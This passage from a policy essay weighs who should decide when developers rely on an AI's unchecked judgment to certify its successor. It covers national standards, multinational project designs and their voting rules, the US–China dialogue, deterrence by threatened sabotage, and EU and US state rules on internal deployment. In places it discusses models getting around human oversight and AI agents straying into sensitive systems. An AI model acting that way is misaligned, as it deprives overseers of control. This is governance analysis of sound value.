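Kahn also finds Pachocki's argument circular. Pachocki hopes that companies will slow down until safety catches up, but he also sees defence as a reason to hurry. These views are compatible only if developers can get the defences they need from models they can still monitor. Nobody has shown that they can, and the two goals will conflict most when a rival is close behind.

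### Whether standards without powers would bind

Suppose CAISI tested a new model under OpenAI's June plan and found that the main evidence for its safety came from an AI whose work nobody had checked. CAISI could recommend that people repeat the tests by other means. The developer would have to publish the finding and its response, but it could disagree and release the model the next day. The developer could also have used the model for research well before the test, since the plan requires evaluation only before public release.

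Some people see this restraint as a strength. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, likes having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly unclassified, because it keeps the process from becoming a licensing regime. Such a regime would let officials stop a dangerous project, but they could also abuse that power.

Standards can have effects even without a licensing requirement. A developer that ignored a published warning would find it harder to defend itself in court if something went wrong, and governments might refuse to buy its models. OpenAI's June plan also includes enforceable penalties for companies that fail to meet their transparency, reporting and safety obligations. These pressures probably work well against ordinary carelessness, but they work less well when a company believes it is about to make a decisive breakthrough, or when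 the harm would be too great for any court to remedy.

Lawmakers could keep most of the advantages of light regulation by reserving binding powers for a few decisions. Developers would need no permission for ordinary research, but they would have to meet a legal condition before relying on an AI's safety verdict that people could not check. This is closer to Chan and colleagues' suggestion of requirements for continued development than to OpenAI's international standards, which leave the choice to each government. Under those standards, a country that wanted to attract developers could adopt the measurements without the condition.

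Companies could instead try to bind themselves by contract, but an agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law, which generally restricts deals to limit output. In its June plan, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Slowing down together would probably need broader legal protection.

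### What developers have done so far

By December 2026 developers had carried out parts of this plan separately. OpenAI paused in September, and Republic World reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Each company chose when to slow down and on what conditions to resume. No shared standard required either of them to stop, and neither had any assurance that the other would slow down at the same time.

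The shared measurements are at just as early a stage. OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity, so other developers can compare themselves with it if they publish theirs on the same terms. METR's review of Anthropic showed that outsiders can examine automated research in some depth, though only on the company's terms. According to Infocom, companies had not agreed on the basic standards for independent evaluation as of September.

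## The case for one multinational project that decides collectively

Under shared standards, each developer would still decide for itself whether to trust its AI. Supporters of a multinational project want several governments to make a single decision instead, through a project they own together. People exposed to the risk would have a say through their governments, and a project without rivals would have no reason to rush.

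A project can have one of these benefits without the other. If ten countries built AI together while American and Chinese companies raced ahead, the ten would have a say only over their own handoff. If one country had a monopoly, it could take its time, but everyone else would have no vote.

A joint project could also improve incentives. Its members would bear much more of the possible loss than a single developer does, so their interests would be closer to the world's. This assumes that member governments give full weight to their citizens' interests.

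*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a multinational project with the alternatives. Companies face pressure from competitors and shareholders, and do not pay for the risks they create. A national project could frighten other states, which might expect the country running it to use advanced AI against them. The paper's preferred option is a US-led project of allied governments, with the biggest training runs in one computing cluster and several decision-makers in charge.

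### Three designs

The oldest and strictest of the main designs is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sets out a design for a mostly European research institution. The research organisation Forethought modelled its design on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

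| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries, perhaps with the United States and China as sponsors | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada at first | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy shares |
| Votes | No rule | Partly weighted by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | Weighted by shares, with 52% for the United States |
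| Funding | Member states, with no formula | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, member states and companies | Members invest in proportion to their shares |
| Security | A site cut off from the internet, with vetted staff | Two tiers, with sensitive work done in-house | Encrypted models, split into parts that the founders hold |
| Results | Members share the benefits | Open release, licences or a controlled service, depending on the danger | The project owns the models, and profits mostly follow shares |
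| Outside projects | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Continue as competitors | Members need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP; non-members that go above it without permission lose AI-related trade |

MAGIC is close to a treaty ban with one licensed exception. Its staff would first try to build a model about as capable as existing ones and prove it safe before moving on to a slightly more capable one. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific and medical discoveries, which members can share at almost no cost. Researchers could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

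RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five separate concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI". The researcher Haydn Belfield's version, which the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* summarises, would centralise the training of frontier models. A separate agency would check that countries used computing power safely, and only countries that accepted its checks could import large numbers of chips.

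Petropoulos and colleagues have the more modest aim of giving Europe trustworthy AI of its own. About €25 billion of their budget would go to data centres. The institution would release its models openly at first, license them to selected companies once they became too dangerous to release openly, and eventually run the most dangerous ones itself. It would compete with American and Chinese developers, adding an entrant to the race.

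Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile because a project with a big lead could pause for months at a time during an intelligence explosion. Members that trained their own large models would have to let inspectors check that those models could not "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The project would therefore have something close to a monopoly on automated AI research, at least among its members.

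### What CERN and Intelsat were set up to do

CERN, founded in 1954, is a good example of how to share costs, but it is not a precedent for a project that would keep its best AI models secret and shut down its rivals. According to Chatham House, member states pooled money and expertise to build particle accelerators on a scale that made new science possible. CERN publishes its science, however, and has never needed to stop anyone else from building a collider.

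CERN's voting rule would also be hard to copy. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). That survey is rough and relies partly on conversations with language models. The United States would probably not accept equal votes in a project built largely on American technology. It stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting there.

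The United States dominated Intelsat at first. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the satellite system alone but chose a joint project to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The interim agreements of 1964 gave it 60.1% of the votes and ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so on those decisions the Europeans could delay the United States but not stop it for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

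The United States got this control by promising to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its share at 40%. By then it had chosen the type of satellite, the decision that mattered most to it. A country that controlled an AI project's early years might likewise get to make the first handoff before it had to share power.

### Who would decide to rely on AI judgment

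None of the three designs has a rule for a handoff. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting procedure. The closest thing to one is in a companion text, *Taking control* (2023), which would let innovation proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial. It does not specify which leaders, how many, or what happens if the experts disagree.

MAGIC's demand for proof might make a handoff unnecessary, because people can check a mathematical proof with simple software, without trusting the AI that wrote it. But someone still has to judge whether the proven property matches what people mean by safety, and nobody has shown how to state that meaning for a general-purpose model. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they hope to find.

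In Petropoulos and colleagues' plan, a board of government representatives, advised by independent experts, approves major decisions to scale up. Approval requires a supermajority, and the founders would negotiate its size. Building a much more capable successor would presumably need this approval. But the board would stay out of daily operations, and the staff might count choosing how to test a model as part of those operations.

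Governments could fit a handoff rule into this plan. Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to agree in advance on triggers for extra oversight, and reliance on an AI's safety verdict could be one of them. They also speculate that AI tools might help outsiders oversee the project, which would be useful but could leave the board relying on AI to supervise the use of AI.

Forethought proposes the most detailed voting rules. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, and everything else needs a simple majority. The major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numerical values that determine its behaviour) and what values to train it on. Relying on AI judgment isn't on the list. Letting a model assess its successor inside the project, before either is deployed, could therefore count as an ordinary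 decision, which the United States could make alone with its 52% of the votes.

Members could close this gap through the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote. But the United States might be able to reach two-thirds and pass major decisions by itself. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, and companies can buy up to 23% of the shares but get no votes. If companies bought the full 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote.

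Australia would at least be a founder. If the eight founders other than the United States split their 15% of the shares equally, Australia would have just under 2%. It would also have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, and that access is probably worth more than its votes.

### Thirteen members and two voting rules

Suppose a project has three large members with 20 votes each and ten small members with 4 votes each, 100 in total. A handoff needs more than 50 votes under a simple majority. Under a double majority, which resembles Forethought's rule for major decisions, it needs at least two thirds of both the votes (67) and the members (9 of the 13).

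| Members acting together | Votes | Simple majority: approve? | Simple majority: block? | Double majority: approve? | Double majority: block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large | 20 | No | No | No | No |
| Two large | 40 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Three large | 60 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Five small | 20 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ten small | 40 | No | No | No | Yes |
| One large and ten small | 60 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
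| Two large and seven small | 68 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under a simple majority, the small members have no influence whenever the three large ones agree, whereas a double majority requires the large members to get at least six small ones on their side. But a double majority also lets five small countries with a fifth of the votes block a handoff that would benefit everyone, and a rival outside the project could stall the handoff by winning over only five governments.

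Neither rule gives any single country a veto. If the three large members were the United States, China and the EU, each would probably demand a veto, and any of them could then block a safe handoff.

The wording of the question matters as much as the voting rule. This section has so far assumed that the staff need permission to rely on the AI. If they could instead rely on it unless the members voted to stop them, the double majority would let any five small countries prevent the members from stopping a handoff. A rule meant to encourage caution would protect the people who wanted to go ahead. And if the staff come to trust the AI gradually, as could happen at a company, there may never be a vote.

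### Concentrated power and stolen secrets

A single project would concentrate an enormous amount of power. Forethought names this as one of its main hesitations, along with bureaucracy and the novelty of the arrangement. It replies that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, since each member has reason to fear the others and will demand safeguards. This is a good argument for choosing a joint project over a purely American one, but a weaker argument for choosing it over well-regulated private companies, which would leave power more spread out.

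The safeguards might fail when they were most needed. Forethought would require six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt a model, if that proves technically feasible. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, and Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat left open whether members could enforce their agreement against a country with a decisive advantage. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat in 1973, having expected its technological lead to shrink, whereas its lead in AGI might grow.

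It is also uncertain how much power the first successful project would have. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists a possible outcome in which competitors soon catch up and not much changes. Concentration of power would then be less of a danger, but the project would also be less able to slow down.

More member countries also means more people who could steal a model. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multinational project might be unable to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule the idea out. Hausenloy and colleagues reply with the example of the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, was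 passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

Strict secrecy can keep governments from seeing the evidence they need to judge a handoff. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting many countries join the ban on outside projects but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Delegates from the other countries would have to vote based on a summary, which an AI might have written if the project were highly automated.

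### Delay and shared mistakes

International organisations can be slow. Forethought cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates, who thought organisations that decide by consensus were worse at solving problems. But supporters can point out that Intelsat took only two years to set up, from the American law of August 1962 to the agreements of August 1964, and started with a small group of countries. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, was running ten months after its proposal.

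Making decisions quickly may be harder than setting up the organisation. If AI progress became ten times as fast, Intelsat's 60-day wait would span as much progress as 20 months does today. A project with no serious rivals could use that time for checking. But if a rival were a few months behind, members would face the same pressure to hurry that companies face now.

A single project would make it less likely that the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, but if its shared judgment were wrong, there would be no competitor with a different approach to notice the mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest the project could run fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make the project somewhat less secure.

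That would help only if the laboratories worked independently. If they all used copies of the same model to assess its successor, the thirteen governments in the example would be voting on one model's assessment. It would be better to give at least one laboratory a different model and forbid it to see the others' conclusions until it had reached its own.

### Whether the United States and China would both join

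Hausenloy and colleagues want both the United States and China as sponsors but do not address whether this is politically feasible. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include China. China could still buy shares, and Forethought excludes Taiwan as a founder partly to make that easier. But China would be joining a project in which its main rival had a majority. It might well prefer to build its own, in which case the race would continue between two blocs.

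ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a precedent for including both the United States and China. Its other members are the EU, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The EU has about 46% of the votes and every other member has about 9%, but many important decisions must be unanimous. However, ITER's members did not have to close their own fusion programmes, and none of them expected the reactor to give anyone military superiority.

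Forethought thinks the United States might join a project of allies because it would keep control of most decisions while gaining money, talent and a secure chip supply. Allies also have more leverage than they had in the 1960s. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Forethought admits that such threats seem far-fetched today and would become more plausible only if governments believed AGI was close.

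Forethought has also suggested a smaller first step. When AI crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. This could start negotiations, though a month is very little time to design a joint project.

### What governments have supported

Official support has come mainly from Europe, and it has been for research projects rather than a monopoly. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted to replicate CERN's success in AI. A Commission spokeswoman later called the reference to CERN symbolic and said the initiative was normally for EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The EU has since planned a research body called RAISE, which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the research hub of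 a CERN for AI if the EU designs it well.

The most concrete step came on 2 December 2026, when France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering support. A public consortium that other states can join will own the laboratory, which will choose its own projects. Its founders want it to work on models of the physical world and tools for scientific research.

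The seven governments are considering giving the laboratory 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for AI. That is about 11,400 processors running all year. If they were H100s, together they would perform a little over a third of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Forethought's proposal would require members to get approval for any single training run that reaches 10²⁷ FLOP. The laboratory may do valuable research, but it is too small to take over frontier development.

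Other proposals would bring in more countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls on "bridge powers" to pool computing power, data and researchers to reach the frontier. The Paris Peace Forum's 2025 paper of the same title puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

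The spending gap is just as wide. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, while Petropoulos and colleagues' budget averages less than €12 billion a year. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht describes what such countries would need for a frontier project and accepts that some readers will see his plan as proof that the project could never work. Even if it did, its members would have no vote on a handoff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

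## The case for leaving the decision to companies and national governments

Opponents of international control would let developers decide whether to hand alignment and AI research over to AI systems, subject to their own governments' laws. They can hold this position without believing that such handoffs are safe, if they think an international body would make worse decisions than a national one or make them too late to matter.

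### Uncertain risks and costly delay

Nobody knows how dangerous automated AI research is. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US government to prepare for it, but even they think the evidence is mixed. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but consider it less clear how much this would speed up AI or whether it would cause severe harm. If better AI would bring cures and wealth, a delay would certainly postpone them.

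In the invented figures used earlier, the world loses 5 units for each year of delay. Suppose a national review of a handoff takes six months and an international one takes two years. The extra 18 months would mean a loss of 7.5 units. If a failed handoff would mean a loss of 10,000 units, the longer review is worthwhile as long as it cuts the chance of failure by at least 0.075 percentage points more than the national review would. If people could recover from a failure and the loss would be only 100 units, the international review would have to cut the chance by at least 7.5 points more.

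People who expect failures to be recoverable have a strong case for national control. People who take the risk of extinction seriously can still prefer it, but they have to argue that international reviewers would catch almost nothing that national ones miss. That may be true, because much of the best information about automated research stays inside companies, as Fist and colleagues point out. A national government can force a company to hand it over, while an international body would probably depend on what governments chose to pass on.

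National governments can also act quickly. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But that rule restrains a rival, and a government may be much slower to restrain its own most valuable companies.

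### Capture, abuse and accountability

If a world regulator wrongly banned a safe research method, no country could try the method and show that the ban was a mistake. Separate national rules would let a country do so. This advantage disappears when a mistake is irreversible, because the most optimistic country then decides for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Rival governments might also use a world regulator against each other, and they already suspect each other's motives. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, an editorial in the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. President Trump said that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want the technology to succeed,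 possibly including China. Officials with these suspicions would find it hard to run a regulator together, let alone trust its decision on a handoff.

Companies can capture a national regulator too, so Fist and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that would probably concentrate power in a few companies.

Voters can replace a national government that makes the wrong decision more easily than a country can leave a treaty. They might also choose stricter rules than rival countries would accept in a treaty. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to the US government's international broadcaster, VOA. But this accountability is limited, because Australians cannot vote in American elections and China's leaders do not face competitive ones.

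Many opponents also expect rivals to cheat, in which case an agreement would hold back only the countries that kept it.

### What the US government wants

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence", or SI, whatever its level of ability. VOA reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". In September he had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax".

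His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports international dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

The Trump administration seems willing to discuss limits with China, the one rival it takes seriously, but not to accept a body in which other countries have a vote. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said the next day that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "Whoever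 wins SI wins".

The United States relies largely on voluntary commitments at home. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If an external auditor found that nobody had checked an AI's safety verdict, the accord would give the auditor no legal power to stop the company from handing research over to the AI.

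### What the Chinese government wants

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the September calls for a slowdown by warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for "open and inclusive" development of AI.

News reports treated this as a rejection of the slowdown. That reading is probably right, but it goes a little further than his words. Mint notes that the question he was answering also included the claim that a Chinese lead in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world, so he may have been objecting mainly to that. Still, China's government sees AI as a source of economic growth and national power, and senior AI executives there have generally not asked for a slowdown.

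Beijing does acknowledge that people could lose control of AI. Its cyberspace regulator updated its safety framework in September and stressed the need to watch whether AI might develop beyond human expectations and control. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which China's State Council published on its website.

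Taken literally, Xi's words would rule out a handoff, because people who cannot check an AI's judgment do not really control the result. But the account does not define human control or include a way to check that either country maintains it.

The Trump administration rejects global governance as such, while the Chinese government speaks in favour of it but objects to arrangements that would slow China down or leave it out.

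### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

What the United States and China have agreed directly is the most important test of whether national governments can manage the danger without an international body. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He wanted to build American practices and values into the talks and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

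China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November.

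Both governments published these terms, though the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese Foreign Ministry the "China-US AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

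In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out.

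Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The table shows how much of the whole process either government has put in writing.

| Date (2026) | What the two sides did or agreed | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| September, before the summit | Held a first dialogue on AI | Statement by China's Commerce Ministry |
| September summit | Agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Statements by both governments |
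| 10 November | Planned to exchange testing methods | Bessent's prepared remarks |
| 19 November | Discussed AI risks and human control | One sentence in the Chinese account |
| 19 November | Agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | None; Bessent described it on television the next day |

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so it does not show whether the channel exists yet. The military agreement is the most substantial result. Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. The two leaders did not put this in writing, although on the same day they issued a joint declaration with Russian President Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be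 fought".

It also has the same weakness as a human sign-off on an AI's safety verdict, because a person can be "involved" in a decision and still defer to the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Bessent did not list automated AI research among the topics, and it does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting. Testing models before release would miss research that developers do with unreleased models. Bessent's phrase about human judgment might cover a handoff, but neither side has explained what the phrase means in practice.

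The incident channel also wouldn't give one country a say in the other's handoff. If a Chinese developer accepted its AI's mistaken judgment that the next model was safe, it would have no incident to report until something went wrong. At that point, the channel could only help the two governments contain the damage, if that were still possible.

These talks also depend on the United States feeling secure in its lead. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the country is ahead makes it easier for him to approve them, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If Bessent meant what he said in May, the Americans might lose interest in talking just as China catches up.

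### Preparing at home and keeping an agreement possible

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, take a middle position in their August 2026 proposals. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for steps that would be worth taking even if automated research turned out to be safe. Any measure has to meet five conditions:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious, irreversible harm.
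- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger never arrives.
- It does not put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

They find 23 measures that pass. Some would improve the government's knowledge and expertise, and others would help society recover from disruptions that AI causes. The measures would also prepare the government to pace automated research if that research crossed a danger threshold.

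Several bills already in Congress would require some disclosure about models that companies use internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to publish a framework describing how they review risk assessments before deploying a model internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

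Rules like these could reveal that a developer has handed work over to AI. A developer whose AI wrote the risk assessment would have to explain how it reviewed that assessment, and would find it awkward to disclose that another AI did the review. But the developer could comply with the rules and still go ahead with the handoff.

Fist and colleagues support legal requirements for disclosures about risk management, but they would let companies decide whether to publish how far they have automated their research. That seems too generous. A government that plans to act at a threshold needs to know when a company has reached it, and the company has an obvious reason not to disclose this.

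On the international side, they want the United States to speed up work on technology that would let countries that distrust each other verify an agreement. This work could be worthwhile even if an agreement will probably never be needed. Suppose the research costs 0.1 units and there is a 5% chance that governments will one day want an agreement worth 20 units that they could not make without the technology. The research then has an expected benefit of 1 unit, ten times its cost. If governments wait until the need is obvious, the technology may not be ready in time.

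They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. China might respond to that pressure by refusing to negotiate, though the events of November offer a little evidence that it would not. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that Xi welcomed Trump warmly only days after the new chip restrictions and that both sides promised more cooperation on AI. But China gives up little by making a vague promise, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that same week.

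### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might restrain each other without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

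A rival has reason to act whether the project succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, one state may gain overwhelming power, and if its makers lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger. The rival could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and eventually attack data centres or their power supplies. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance what they would do at each stage, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

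The threat works only if the state expects its rivals to carry it out successfully. Suppose success is worth *G* to the state and having its project sabotaged would cost it *L*. It has a reason to hold back only if the chance that its rivals stop it is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 100 and *L* is 25, that chance must be above 80%. If leaders come to believe that success is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to about 98%. Deterrence therefore weakens as the value of success grows, unless the expected loss from sabotage grows as well.

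Rivals would struggle to reach such high odds against a handoff. They can see a huge data centre by satellite, but not a manager's decision to trust a safety verdict. They would have to attack early, perhaps hitting a project that posed no danger, or risk acting too late. Destroying a data centre achieves little if the developer has copied the model elsewhere. Both the United States and China could also threaten nuclear retaliation.

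Supporters can reply that sabotage can be useful without ending a project, since repeated setbacks might persuade a government to negotiate. They can also point out that MIRI's draft treaty relies on sabotage as a late resort. But the treaty's members would first agree on what was forbidden and try inspections and sanctions.

Deterrence gives outsiders influence over a handoff only if they can carry out an attack. The United States and China could threaten each other's projects, but Australia would have to hope that one of them objected on its behalf. A state's threats against its rivals also don't stop its own companies from making a mistake.

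Accidents would add to these dangers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that if AI agents strayed into sensitive American or Chinese systems, as OpenAI's did in Australia, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. This would be even harder if both governments already expected sabotage. An incident channel could prevent a mistaken retaliation, which may be the best reason for the two countries to finish setting it up.

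## Whether outsiders could see a limit being broken

Every limit discussed so far, from a treaty ban to a threat of sabotage, works only if someone outside the developer notices a breach. Automated AI research is hard for outsiders to notice because developers do it with models they have not yet released. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) recounts that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

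Internal deployment means a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how it differs from a product launch. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and may let them edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. There may also be no launch date, because a model can change from an experiment into something the company relies on through small daily changes. If a rule takes effect only at release, an automated researcher may have finished its work before the rule applies.

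### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not clearly cover internal deployment, but Pistillo thinks it probably does. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system "into service" in the EU, which Article 3 defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. An American developer that gave its research agent to staff in a European office would probably be covered. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only once a developer places a model on the market. However, under Recital 97, an explanatory passage, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A research agent is such a system because it connects a model to code, chips and other tools.

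The same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to offering others a product or service, as long as they don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research agents fit this description, though its next product might depend on them. Article 2(6) also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this should not include speeding up commercial model development. A developer that kept both its agents and their output out of Europe might avoid the Act until it released something there.

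The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It also asks developers to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. An honest answer could reveal that a developer has handed this work to a model. But the question is part of a detailed report due when a developer places a model on the market. For models that stay inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. Developers also decide for themselves whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

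California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more directly. Both require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. They have to review the assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.

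The two laws differ in how the state would learn about a problem. New York makes large developers register and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but its law does not protect whistleblowers. California has no register and allows 15 days, but it protects employees who work on such risks and report their concerns. Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

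Suppose a Californian developer lets its model certify a more capable successor in February and puts the successor to work on research the next day. If the company trusts the model's verdict, it can honestly report low risk in its next quarterly summary. The state gets the summary without the test data behind it and has no independent way to check it. By the time the summary arrives, the company may have retrained the successor several times.

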